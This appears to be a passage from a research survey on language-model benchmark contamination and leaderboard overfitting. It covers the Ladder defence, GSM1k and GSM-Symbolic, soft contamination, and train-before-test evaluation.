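The item count is also a poor measure of secrecy, because a developer can make practice material from the 101 skills and 100 topics without having the items. Every prompt includes some of these skills and topics, with a definition and an example of each skill. Yu and colleagues note that on the order of N log N + T log T prompts, for N skills and T topics, will probably reveal both lists in full.

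They give no worked example, but the arithmetic from their list sizes is short. At k = 4, a given skill is missing from one random prompt with probability 1 − 4/101, and from 100 prompts with probability

(1 − 4/101)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.018.

The chance that a given topic never appears in a test of 100 items is (1 − 1/100)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. Whoever runs the tested model therefore sees about 98% of the skills and 63% of the topics in a single test. GPT-4 took the test at five values of k. If each used a separate draw of 100 items, the 500 prompts would have contained about 99% of the topics and, almost certainly, every skill.

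A tester who runs a downloaded model on private machines avoids sending the prompts to its developer. But the grader must also be given the skill definitions, so when GPT-4 is the grader, they go to OpenAI, whichever model is being tested. The held-back list was therefore secret from the public and most developers, but not from OpenAI, whose model came first. There is no evidence that OpenAI trained on the definitions.

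*AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) recommends that testers treat an evaluation as leaked as soon as they share its data online or send it "over the wire" to a model. It proposes competitions instead, in which independent teams attempt the same task in parallel within a fixed period, so that nobody has time to learn from an earlier round. If sending data to a model counts as a leak, a Skill-Mix list can be used for about one test of any model that its developer hosts. This standard is severe, since sending a prompt only creates an opportunity to train on it. But an outsider usually can't tell whether the company did so, and writing a new list of 101 gradable skills takes much more work than making a new draw from the old one.

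### How scores alone give a hidden test away

Even if no item or list leaks, people can still learn something about a hidden test from the scores. Computer scientists worked this out for machine-learning competitions such as those on the website Kaggle. Entrants receive the test items without the answers and submit predicted answers as often as the rules allow. A public leaderboard shows their scores on one part of the test, and their scores on the rest decide the final ranking.

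Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no knowledge of the subject. On a test with n yes-or-no items, the attacker submits k lists of random answers and keeps those that score above 50%. The attacker then combines these lists by taking a majority vote on each item, so their small advantages over chance add up. With n = 4,000 and k = 1,000, a rough calculation gives the combined list a public score of about 61%, though it would still score 50% on new items.

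The false gain is proportional to √(k/n), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of answers that count toward the public score. Rounding the scores a little doesn't prevent it. Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with 12,000 random answers, of which 4,000 counted for the public leaderboard. The standard leaderboard became strongly biased, but the final submission scored near chance on the other 8,000.

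Their remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when an entrant clearly improves on their own previous best. It works as follows:

1. The organiser sets a margin, for example one percentage point.
2. The entrant submits answers, and the organiser computes the error rate privately.
3. If the error rate beats the entrant's best published rate by more than the margin, the organiser publishes it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin.
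4. Otherwise the organiser repeats the old rate.

An entrant with a published error rate of 20% who submits a version with 19.6% errors sees 20% again, while a version with 18.2% errors changes the published rate to 18%. The attack depends on learning from tiny differences between bad submissions, which the Ladder hides. The Ladder also limits how often an entrant can learn a new number, since an error rate can fall by a full percentage point at most 100 times.

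Blum and Hardt proved that the Ladder's error is at most of order (log k / n)^(1/3), however the entrant uses the feedback. They also proved that no method can get the error below the order of √(log k / n). Between 100 and 10,000 submissions, the false gain possible on an ordinary leaderboard rises tenfold, while the Ladder's upper bound rises by about a quarter. The guarantee covers only the best result so far because, under a standard assumption about computing, no efficient method can accurately score every submission in a very long series adapted to earlier feedback.

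They then took 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality and tried a version of the Ladder that uses a significance test to set its own margin. The ranking hardly changed, and the few swaps in the top ten were not statistically significant. This shows that the Ladder does little harm to an honest contest, but not that it protects real contests from overfitting (fitting the particular test instead of the underlying task), because this one had little overfitting to correct.

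The method works less well when an entrant has several accounts, because each account gets its own feedback. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that keeping the same accuracy then requires the amount of test data to grow in proportion to the number of accounts. A company that enters many versions of a model under different names would cause the same problem. The guarantee is also almost useless for small tests such as Skill-Mix, which normally uses 100 combinations. Ignoring constants and logarithms, limiting the error to one percentage point requires about a million items. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) reduced this to about 100,000 by adding randomness, and showed that any further gain would require progress on a general statistical problem on which progress has stalled for years.

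The worst case also seems to be rare. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compares public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and reports little evidence of substantial overfitting. Blum and Hardt had suggested that entrants avoid overfitting when they use the leaderboard only to check whether a new version clearly beats their last one, which is the behavior the Ladder enforces. Because Kaggle's entrants never saw the hidden answers, the finding is reassuring about feedback from scores but doesn't address test items that end up in training text.

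An item generator removes much of the feedback problem because there are no fixed answers to fit, but developers can still pick the luckiest result. Suppose they test 20 equally good versions of a model, each with a true full-mark rate of 36%, on 100 combinations each. The best will score about 45% by luck. Anyone who holds the lists can then generate another hundred items, retest that version and see its score fall back toward 36%.

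### Tests that change with the models

Another response to worn-out tests is a dynamic benchmark. People look for items that the current model gets wrong and add them to the collection, and developers train the next model on the expanded collection. The hope is that the test will get harder as the models improve, and that the harder items will help them keep improving.

Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022) examined the second hope in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*. They assumed that developers can always train a model to an error rate of at most ε on the current collection, and that annotators always find the model's mistakes. After three rounds, a majority vote of the three models has an error rate on the order of ε², which is on the order of 1% when ε is 10%. The vote is wrong only where at least two models are wrong, and the added items make such overlaps rare.

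More rounds may not reduce the error further. Shirali and colleagues constructed cases in which the error never falls below ε²/8, however many rounds follow, because new models get wrong some items that earlier ones got right. They also simulated the process on two real datasets, 100 times on CIFAR-10 (small pictures) and 50 times on SNLI (sentence pairs). Although they had chosen the items so that a perfect score was possible, the error levelled off above zero on both. A more elaborate design, which runs the three-round process three times and combines the results, reduces the error to order ε³ but takes nine rounds of annotation.

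Wrong labels make this problem worse because no model can reliably predict a random label. Annotators who collect items that models fail therefore keep collecting mislabelled ones, which can come to make up a large part of the test. Skill-Mix is made harder by adding skills or dropping common ones, not by selecting items that models fail. But if its developers began keeping the combinations that every model fails, they would collect the grader's mistakes along with the hard items.

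These results are about whether a changing benchmark produces better models. They don't show that new items measure existing models badly, which is the question for an open testing ecosystem.

### What benchmarks can still do

Moritz Hardt, who worked on the Ladder and on dynamic benchmarks, has since written a book about benchmarking. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that, as of October 2026, he considered benchmarks fundamentally broken but not beyond repair. He gives his reasons in the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*. According to statistical theory, researchers should have locked their test sets away. Instead, they put them on the internet, competed on them for years, and still made progress.

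His explanation is that rankings carry over from one test to another, while scores do not. Models that did better on ImageNet, the main image-recognition benchmark of the 2010s, generally did better on other image collections too. Researchers built a deliberately different collection, ImageNot, from noisy web data and trained the main models of that period on it from scratch. The models ranked in the same order as on ImageNet. On this view, GPT-4's first place on Skill-Mix is a more useful result than its score of .36 at k = 5, which already changed with the scoring rules.

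Hardt doubts that the old stability extends to language models. The ImageNet models all learned from the same training set, but nobody outside the companies knows how well they have prepared each language model for a test. He thinks giving every model the same preparation first can fix this. The problem of combining many tasks into one ranking is harder to fix. He compares it to an election, where no system of counting votes is free of paradoxes. The more varied the tasks, the more the ranking depends on irrelevant changes, and adding a few weak models to a popular benchmark can reverse the order of the leaders. A set of Skill-Mix tests in law, coding and economics would have this problem if someone averaged the results into a single ranking. Separate rankings for each field would avoid it.

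He is least hopeful about tests of models that are at least as capable as their graders. Statistical methods can use some human marks to correct a model grader's bias, but in these tests even the best possible correction helps no more than doubling the number of human marks would.

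## Experiments that train models on test items or on similar ones

Outsiders can't measure how much of a commercial model's score comes from earlier exposure to the test, because they don't know what the model trained on. Researchers who train their own models can add a known amount of test material and measure how it affects the score.

### Copies of a test in the training text

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, trained models on test items from MATH, a benchmark whose test set has 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. They pretrained models of five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (weights), on educational web pages mixed with between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test set. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary text. Each model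 had 20 tokens of text per parameter in total, so every added copy displaced some web pages.

The models had to write out solutions, and a program compared the final answers with the key. The researchers first had to repair that program because EleutherAI's harness scored MATH's reference solutions at only about 70%. The project fixed this fault in August 2025.

Ten or fewer copies barely changed the scores, but around 100 copies raised them to nearly the maximum. Larger models gained more from the same number of copies.

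The gain came entirely from memorisation. When the researchers reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or changed the numbers but kept the wording, the models solved at most two in 5,000. Models that had never seen the test did no better or worse. But none of these models could do competition mathematics, so the experiment can't show whether a more capable model would learn something useful from the copies.

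The researchers also asked how much computing power a leaked test is worth. For each number of copies R, they fitted a scaling law, a curve that relates a model's loss to the computing power C spent on pretraining:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R)).

The loss L measures how badly the model predicts the text of the correct solutions, and E(R) is the floor that remains however much computing power is added. The floor fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316, which raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct next token from under 3% to about 97%. With one copy, almost every model had a lower loss than the estimated floor with no copies. Taken literally, this means that one copy lowers the loss more than unlimited computing power would, but the floor with no copies is extrapolated from five small models and one collection of web pages. A lower loss also doesn't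 mean that a model can solve the problems, and the models that had seen one copy still scored close to zero.

### How later training and sampling change the gain

The researchers diluted the copies by training some models on more fresh web pages, using up to 16 times the standard amount of text. The extra text lowered the test loss of clean models, as expected, but raised the loss of heavily contaminated ones. The number of copies at which extra text began to raise the loss fell from 32 in the smallest model to one in the 93-million-parameter model. The researchers take this to mean that larger models lose the advantage from contamination more easily.

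Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples, had a similar effect. When the researchers fine-tuned models on MATH's separate set of training problems, those that had been trained on fewer than 10 copies of the test improved on it, while those that had been trained on more than 10 got worse. Yet on problems with changed numbers, the loss fell in 14 of 17 cases. The contaminated models were learning some mathematics while forgetting the memorised solutions. If a model's test score drops after sensible training, the reason may therefore be that it is forgetting solutions it had memorised.

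Scores also depend on temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks tokens. At 0 the model always picks the most likely token, and at higher values it more often picks others. Scores held steady up to a temperature of about 0.56. At a temperature of 1, the scores of lightly contaminated models roughly halved, but those of heavily contaminated models fell by a factor of up to 40.

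A model that recites a solution has to get nearly every token right. If it gives each one a 99% chance, it will finish a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution less than 2% of the time. Real models become surer as they go along. Schaeffer and colleagues found that the loss at token t is usually close to

E + A · t^(−α).

If E is clearly above zero, the chance of reciting the whole solution falls exponentially with its length. If E is about zero and α is at most 1, the chance falls more slowly but still approaches zero. If α is above 1, the chance levels off, and the model can recite solutions of any length. Raising the temperature has a similar effect to lowering α. The researchers suggest that testers could look for contamination by raising the temperature and checking for an unusually steep drop, which requires no access to the training text.

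### Forgetting in larger models

Meta's Llama 3 405B has more than a thousand times as many parameters as the largest model in this experiment. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the threshold of 100 copies may differ at that scale. The test's share of the training text is probably a better guide than the number of copies. One hundred copies of the MATH test come to about 140 million tokens, which is a fifth of the training text for the smallest model in the experiment and 2% for the largest. They would make up about 0.001% of a training run of 15 trillion tokens.

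Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, used somewhat larger models and multiple-choice questions. They put some questions from seven benchmarks into the training text between 4 and 144 times and kept 10,000 others out. When trained on 20 tokens per parameter, a 1.6-billion-parameter model scored 52% on questions it had not seen, 68% on those it had seen four times and 95% on those seen 144 times.

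Further training removed most or all of the gain from seeing test questions. A small model was trained on the questions early on, then on clean text amounting to 100 tokens per parameter. Afterwards it did no better on questions it had seen 144 times than on new ones. The researchers then took a partly trained copy of OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and trained it on benchmark questions four times. Its accuracy on them rose by an average of 17 percentage points. After 13% of the remaining training, 87% of that gain had disappeared, leaving about two points.

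Many companies now train on far more than 20 tokens per parameter, so a few copies of a test question early in pretraining probably do little harm. But Bordt and colleagues found the strongest overfitting on questions that recurred throughout the run, and questions from a popular benchmark appear on many web pages. Models also see little new text that could make them forget material from the last stages of training, which is where developers put deliberately chosen examples.

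### Cramming for Skill-Mix

An item generator keeps most test items from appearing word for word in training data, but a developer can still train on similar items. Haoyu Zhao and four of Skill-Mix's designers tried this in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*. They had GPT-4 write and grade Skill-Mix answers, and kept only those with full marks. This left 13,957 texts, of which 4,077 showed one skill, 6,277 showed two and 3,603 showed three. They fine-tuned two small free models on these texts, LLaMA-2-13B-Chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2.

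To test whether the training carried over to unfamiliar skills, the researchers divided the 101 skills by category. A random split would have put closely related skills, such as two kinds of fallacy, in both groups. The texts with two or three skills used only the 53 literary and rhetorical ones. The researchers kept the other 48 for testing, which cover logic, reasoning, theory of mind, pragmatics (how context shapes meaning), common sense and physical knowledge. They also set aside half of the topics.

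The held-out skills were not completely new to the models, because the single-skill texts covered all 101. The researchers wanted each model to know every skill before they tested whether it could combine them. These are the full-mark rates on combinations of held-out skills, under the rule that a skill named in the text earns no point:

| Model and training texts | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
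|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B, no extra training | .28 | .04 | .01 | .00 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, one skill per text | .43 | .05 | .01 | .00 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, one or two skills | .75 | .25 | .05 | .02 |
| LLaMA-2-13B, one to three skills | .78 | .37 | .09 | .02 |
| Mistral-7B, no extra training | .48 | .08 | .01 | .01 |
| Mistral-7B, one skill per text | .64 | .20 | .05 | .04 |
| Mistral-7B, one or two skills | .85 | .37 | .17 | .10 |
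| Mistral-7B, one to three skills | .86 | .49 | .26 | .13 |

At k = 3, the full training raised LLaMA's rate from 4% to 37% and Mistral's from 8% to 49%. Training on single skills explains almost none of LLaMA's gain and a little under a third of Mistral's. Both models also improved at k = 4, although no training text combined more than three skills.

On the full list of skills, the trained Mistral model scored .54 at k = 3. In 2023, under the same rule against naming skills, GPT-4 had scored .63 and GPT-3.5-turbo .10. Training on about 14,000 practice texts had therefore raised a small model's score far above GPT-3.5-turbo's and close to GPT-4's. At k = 5, Mistral still scored well below GPT-4, at .04 compared with .24.

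GPT-4 wrote the training texts and also graded the test, so it might have given higher scores to answers that resembled its own. To check, the researchers also had Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus grade LLaMA's answers on the full list. At k = 3, LLaMA's score rose from .07 to .57 with Claude as grader, compared with .02 to .33 with GPT-4. Claude gave higher scores overall, but it also gave full marks to most of the combinations that received them from GPT-4, so GPT-4's preference for its own style can't explain the whole gain.

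### General ability or practice for the test?

The researchers think the models acquired a "meta-skill", a general ability to combine skills. Training on metaphors and other literary devices helped the models combine logical fallacies and folk physics, and training on combinations of two or three skills helped them combine four. The theory behind Skill-Mix doesn't predict this, since it assumes a model can combine only as many skills as its training texts do.

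The results could also mean that the models learned how to do well on this particular test. Every Skill-Mix item has the same two-step prompt, the same tight sentence limit and the same kind of grader. Training on thousands of successful answers teaches a model to fit the required skills into a short text and make each one obvious enough to earn its point. This helps as much when the list of skills is secret as when it is public.

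On either reading, the held-back list gives less protection than hoped for in the 2023 proposal. A developer doesn't need the secret skills to train a model for the test, because a list of literary devices from Wikipedia would be enough. Even the ten public skills and ten public topics yield 1,200 different three-skill items.

One result gives more support for holding back a list of skills. The researchers added about 1,000 texts, each combining four skills, to the training data and tested the models at k = 5 with the common skills removed. On the literary and rhetorical skills, LLaMA's rate rose from .03 to .16 and Mistral's from .00 to .23. On the held-out skills, LLaMA's went from .02 to .05 and Mistral's from .03 to .02. Most of the improvement seems to have been on the skills that the models had practised combining, though with rates this low a few lucky answers could noticeably change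 the figures.

Separating the two readings would require testing the trained models on tasks that combine skills but look nothing like Skill-Mix. Mathematics problems that mix two topics or programming tasks with several constraints would do, provided that a program can check the answers. The test should also include a control model that has had the same amount of fine-tuning on good GPT-4 texts that don't combine skills. If the Skill-Mix model beats the control on the new tasks, it has gained a general ability, but if it wins only on Skill-Mix, it has crammed. Zhao and his co-authors tested the models only on Skill-Mix and left other settings to future work.

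The new tasks must be neither too close to the training tasks nor too far from them. *GDPevo* (2026) presents a benchmark of business tasks that spreads simple rules across its training tasks and recombines them in its test tasks, much as Skill-Mix does with skills. The paper warns that if the training demonstrates the test procedure directly, an improvement may only mean that the model has reused a template. If the training and test tasks are unrelated, a lack of improvement doesn't show whether the model can learn.

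### Training on reworded test items

In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a model with public training data, on "semantic duplicates" of items from ordinary benchmarks. These are tasks with different wording but the same solution. The researchers made duplicates of half of a benchmark's items, then tested the model on both halves and on a related benchmark.

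On MuSR, a set of reasoning problems built around short stories, accuracy rose by about 20 percentage points on both the half used for training and the half held out, whether the model was trained on exact copies or reworded versions. On MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, exact copies added 17 points on the half used for training and 2 on the other, while reworded versions added 9 and 7. Scores on related benchmarks mostly did not improve. Spiesberger and colleagues call this shallow generalisation because the model gets better at new items from the same benchmark but not at the wider ability.

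The result fits the interpretation of the Skill-Mix experiment as cramming, but the comparison benchmarks were weak. Olmo scored 28% on the one paired with MuSR, where guessing would give about 24%, so a modest improvement in reasoning might not have shown up. Some of the improvement may also have come from learning Claude's way of reasoning, because Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the worked answers used in training, and answers from a better model produced larger gains.

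Even light exposure produces the effect. The researchers estimate that duplicates occur naturally at a rate of about four in 10,000 training items. At that rate, training on reworded MuSR items still raised scores on unseen items by 10 to 11 points in Olmo 3 and two Qwen models. None of the usual filters that the researchers tried removed more than 6.5% of the duplicates they had found in Olmo's training data.

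This is very different from the result with the copies of MATH, where tiny models gained nothing on reworded problems. A more capable model can apparently learn a leaked item's method as well as its wording. Learning the method is the more serious problem for an item generator, since every new item calls for the same methods as the last.

### Giving every model the same preparation

Moritz Hardt and his colleagues assume that developers will train for the test. Hardt, with two co-authors, calls the practice "training on the test task" and doesn't consider it cheating. It can be done without putting any test items in the training data, for example by adding question-and-answer examples to the pretraining text or by choosing that text according to how much it helps on benchmarks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes one way to choose the text,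 in which a small program learns to recognise documents similar to benchmark examples and keeps the most similar 10%.

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) measured the effect in 56 models. For the same computing power, models trained after November 2023 beat older ones by about 7 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and by 19 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The researchers then fine-tuned all the models on the same practice material, roughly 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 maths examples for GSM8K. The older models improved much more, and both gaps shrank to about half a point.

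Memorised answers probably don't explain the original gaps. The newer models had become better at multiple-choice tests without knowing more science. On ARC, they had no advantage when the researchers compared the probabilities the models gave to the full text of each answer, but they led by 12 points when the same questions had lettered options.

Hardt's group compares this to the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, where runners who had trained at high altitude had an advantage. The organisers didn't ban altitude training, and other athletes took it up. For language models, the group proposes "train-before-test", in which the tester trains every model on the same practice data before testing it.

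Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, applied train-before-test to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. They used Kendall's τ to measure how well the rankings on two benchmarks agreed. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average τ rose from 0.52 to 0.76. Ignoring ties, two benchmarks put a random pair of models in the same order 88% of the time, up from 76%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks.

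Developers' incentives offer another argument for training every model before the test. *Leaderboard Incentives*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, treats benchmarking as a game between developers. It proves that current benchmarks have no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer can gain by changing only its own strategy. Under mild conditions, training every model first creates exactly one equilibrium, in which the ranking follows the models' underlying quality.

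The method measures what a model could do after extra training, which matters to a company that plans to adapt the model, but someone who will use the model unchanged needs its score without that training. The choice of training data also affects the result. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets in turn, and its accuracy on a set of MATH problems varied by over 16% depending on the dataset.

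Their alternative needs only one example with a known answer. The model first trains on that example, then on the test questions without their answers, and receives a reward when its answer matches the majority of its own attempts. After this preparation, the choice of example changed the result by less than 1%. Fine-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model had outscored the original by an average of 27 points, and preparing the models this way removed most of that lead. One version kept its lead. It had been trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, so that training had probably taught it more than familiarity with the task.

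### Generators as a source of practice

Zhang and colleagues note that many benchmarks no longer come with training data, which makes train-before-test hard to apply. An open item generator solves this, because anyone can run it to make as many practice items as they like. Reasoning Gym, a free library from 2025, has more than 100 generators for puzzles and problems in fields such as algebra, logic and graph theory. Each comes with a program that checks the answers, and users can adjust the difficulty. Its makers designed it for training models by trial and error, but the same code can produce a test. Also in 2025, the company Prime Intellect opened the Environments Hub, a public collection where developers share automatically scored tasks for training and testing models.

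Training a model on items from a test's public generator is a form of teaching to the test, and checks for leaked items don't detect it. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026), for instance, compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items, looking for shared passages, near-copies and similar meaning. Such a check can find a training task that repeats a test item, but two items drawn at random from the same generator can pass it even though they require the same method.

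The makers of a generator could instead publish a practice set and have testers train every model on it before drawing new items for the exam. For Skill-Mix, the practice set could come from the public skills and the exam from the secret ones. Testers can do this with any model whose weights are free to download, but they would need the companies' help with the leading commercial models, since some providers make fine-tuning difficult.

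## Comparisons of old test items with new ones

When a released model's training text is secret, outsiders can still look for signs of exposure by giving the model two sets of items, one that has been public for years and one that it is unlikely to have seen. If the sets are equally hard and the model does worse on the new one, earlier exposure to the old items is a likely cause. The gap between the scores has other parts too:

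score on old items − score on new items = gain from exposure + effect of any difference in difficulty + chance.

The new items may be harder because they contain larger numbers, or because rewording made a clear question ambiguous. Topics also drift over time, so this year's news stories or programming problems may be harder than those of three years ago. Testing many models helps distinguish harder items from the effects of prior exposure, because harder items should lower the scores of all models of similar ability, while exposure should affect only the models trained on the old items.

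Comparing old test items with new ones is a poor way to detect whether a model was trained on the old ones. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained a model on half of the reasoning problems in MuSR, its accuracy rose about as much on the other half as on the half it had seen. Comparing the two halves would therefore have shown almost no gap.

### A new twin for an old test

OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school maths problems, in 2021. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built a comparable test called GSM1k. The team, from the data company Scale AI, showed human writers three GSM8K problems at a time and asked them to write new ones with the same number of steps, without using language models. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team dropped any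 problem where the two answers differed. This step and a quality audit cut 2,108 problems to 1,375. The team dropped another 170 so that the numbers in the answers would be about as large as those in GSM8K, since models make more mistakes with large numbers.

The new problems seem to be no harder than the old ones. People who tried to pick out the one GSM1k problem in a group of five succeeded 21.8% of the time, against 20% for guessing. Fourteen people, given 15 minutes for each set, solved an average of 4.4 new problems and 4.1 old ones, though a test with so few people could have missed a modest difference. Two models trained only on older text also did about equally well on both sets, but they were so weak at maths that a difference would have been hard to detect.

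The models with the largest gaps scored about 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. With this many items, chance alone can produce a gap of three or four points. Microsoft's Phi models and most of Mistral's had a gap at almost every size and version, and so did several little-known models near the top of the Open LLM Leaderboard. The leading models of 2024 from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had little or no gap.

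A model that scores as well on new items as on old ones may still have seen the old ones in training. Mistral Large had no gap between the two scores, although smaller Mistral models did, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the training data of only its largest model. They think it more likely that a strong enough model can solve the new problems whether or not it has seen the old ones. Even the models with large gaps had learned some maths. Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems, GSM1k, but still solved more than half of them.

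A gap also doesn't prove that test items leaked. The team calculated the probability each model gave to the text of GSM8K, since models usually give higher probabilities to text they have trained on. The rank correlation between this measure and the gap was only 0.36. Llemma, a family of models with public training data, had trained on a few GSM8K problems and gave the text a very high probability, but had almost no gap. One maths model with a large gap gave the text a fairly low probability. It may have learned correct lines of reasoning from the system that rewarded it during training. Other developers may have trained on similar problems, or released whichever version of a model did best on GSM8K.

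### Old problems with new names and numbers

Templates are a cheaper source of new items than human writers. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates. An invented problem such as "Mia buys 6 pens at $4 each" would become "[name] buys [x] [things] at $[y] each", with rules that keep the answer a whole number. The researchers, most of them at Apple, filled in each template 50 times, which gave 50 sets of 100 problems. They tested 25 models, including these:

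| Model | Original 100 problems | Average on new versions |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.1 | 42.0% | 30.5% |
| Phi-2 | 53.0% | 41.4% |
| Mathstral-7B | 80.0% | 74.0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% |
| o1-mini | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% |

Changing the numbers in test items lowered the scores of most models, while changing only the names had little effect. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested contamination as one explanation. They also proposed that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and could not reason logically.

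The statistics don't support such a broad conclusion. Phi-3.5-mini's scores on its best and worst sets differed by about 15 points, which the researchers took as a sign of fragile reasoning. But if a model has an 82% chance of solving each problem, chance alone would produce a gap of about 17 points between its best and worst scores on 50 sets of 100 problems. Several pairs of related models also have identical published scores on the new versions, down to the decimal, so some rows may be copying errors. The table above omits those pairs.

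Mirzadeh and colleagues also tested for significance as if each model's score on the original 100 problems were exact, although a score of 88% on 100 problems is uncertain by about six points in either direction. *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, published in ICLR Blogposts, argues for a stricter analysis. In an appendix, Mirzadeh and colleagues defend their assumptions but accept that the results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

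Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models with a method that allows for some problems being harder than others. Only eight models showed a significant change. The new versions also contained larger numbers than the originals, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had reported no significant increase in the range of the numbers. When the analysis accounted for the larger numbers, four of the eight changes were no longer significant.

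The wording of the prompt also mattered. Five of the eight models no longer showed a significant drop under any of four alternative prompts. For two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral-7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training. A test on 100 templates can easily miss a drop of a few points, so the other models may have been exposed to the old test items too. But GSM-Symbolic is good evidence of memorisation for only a few small models of its time.

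### When the new wording is the problem

Mirzadeh and colleagues made another version of the test by adding an irrelevant detail to each problem. In one problem, a boy picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's kiwis are "a bit smaller than average". Models often subtracted these five from the total. GPT-4o's score fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and o1-preview's from 92.7% to 77.4%.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a March 2026 rerun with GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its version with the irrelevant details, so the experimenters had Opus write 945 new items. On the full set, they found almost the same drop as in 2024. They then had GPT-5.5 remove every item whose added detail might reasonably change the answer, which left 117. On these, the models lost between 0 and 2 points, and no drop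 was statistically distinguishable from zero.

The filtered set is too small to rule out a drop of a few points, and a second model used as an auditor gave different verdicts on many items. Still, most of the original drop probably came from ambiguous questions. People might also be confused by a maths problem that mentions small kiwis when that detail is irrelevant.

Rewording MMLU questions produced a similarly unclear result. Reddy and Karmakar had GPT-4o paraphrase 100 questions and also rewrite them to describe things indirectly, then tested six models on the originals and both rewrites. Average accuracy fell by 5 points on the paraphrases and 7 on the indirect versions, but GPT-4o's accuracy rose by 9 points on the paraphrases it had written. When the paper groups the same answers by subject, it also gives the average drop on the indirect versions as 11.5 points rather than 7, so its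 figures are not a reliable measure of memorisation.

### Items dated after a model's training

Some tests keep adding items and record when each one appeared. A tester can then use only items published after the model's cut-off, the date of the newest text in its training data. The tester can also compare the model's scores on items from before and after the cut-off. A sudden drop at that date suggests that the training data included older items.

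*LiveCodeBench* (2024) applies this design to programming problems. It reports signs of contamination in the models tested, and possible overfitting to the older benchmark HumanEval. LiveBench covers reasoning, coding, maths and writing. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that LiveBench takes questions from recent public benchmarks and updates them monthly. A question that is new to LiveBench may therefore have been public for some time.

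The method also depends on knowing the cut-off. He and colleagues list it as unknown for two of the six models they tested, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Even when the cut-off is known, a fall in scores may mean only that later items are harder or cover different subjects. In earlier research on fact-checking, one group found that models did worse on claims from after their cut-off, another found no abrupt drop, and a third found a drop only for true claims.

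### Does new mean clean?

He and colleagues tested this directly with 901 claims that fact-checkers had examined between October and December 2025. They first asked each model to write a fact-checking article from memory. They then compared the evidence in it with the evidence in the human fact-checker's article, and flagged a claim as potentially contaminated if the two matched closely on three measures of similarity. Finally, they had the models check the claims with web search. The last two columns give the accuracy of those checks:

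| Model | Claims flagged | Accuracy on flagged claims | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 17.1% | 61.0% | 52.9% |
| Gemini-3.0-Flash | 20.1% | 74.6% | 66.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 20.3% | 57.9% | 52.9% |
| Gemini-3.0-Pro | 22.9% | 71.4% | 60.9% |
| GPT-4o-Mini | 23.0% | 65.2% | 55.6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29.3% | 74.6% | 63.7% |

The new claims were less contaminated than those in an older benchmark, which dated from 2020 or earlier and on which the models' evidence matched the human evidence more closely on average. But between 17% and 29% of the new claims were potentially contaminated. Some came from new articles about old events. One claim from December 2025 was about an English town that had cancelled its fireworks in 2022 for the sake of a walrus. Others could be checked by combining known facts. A claim that Barron Trump would run for the US Senate in 2028 was new,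 but a model could reject it from his year of birth and the minimum age for senators.

This is a broad definition of contamination. Working out that someone is too young for the Senate is reasoning from general knowledge, and most tests would reward it. It is a problem here because the benchmark is supposed to measure how well a model finds evidence it doesn't already have.

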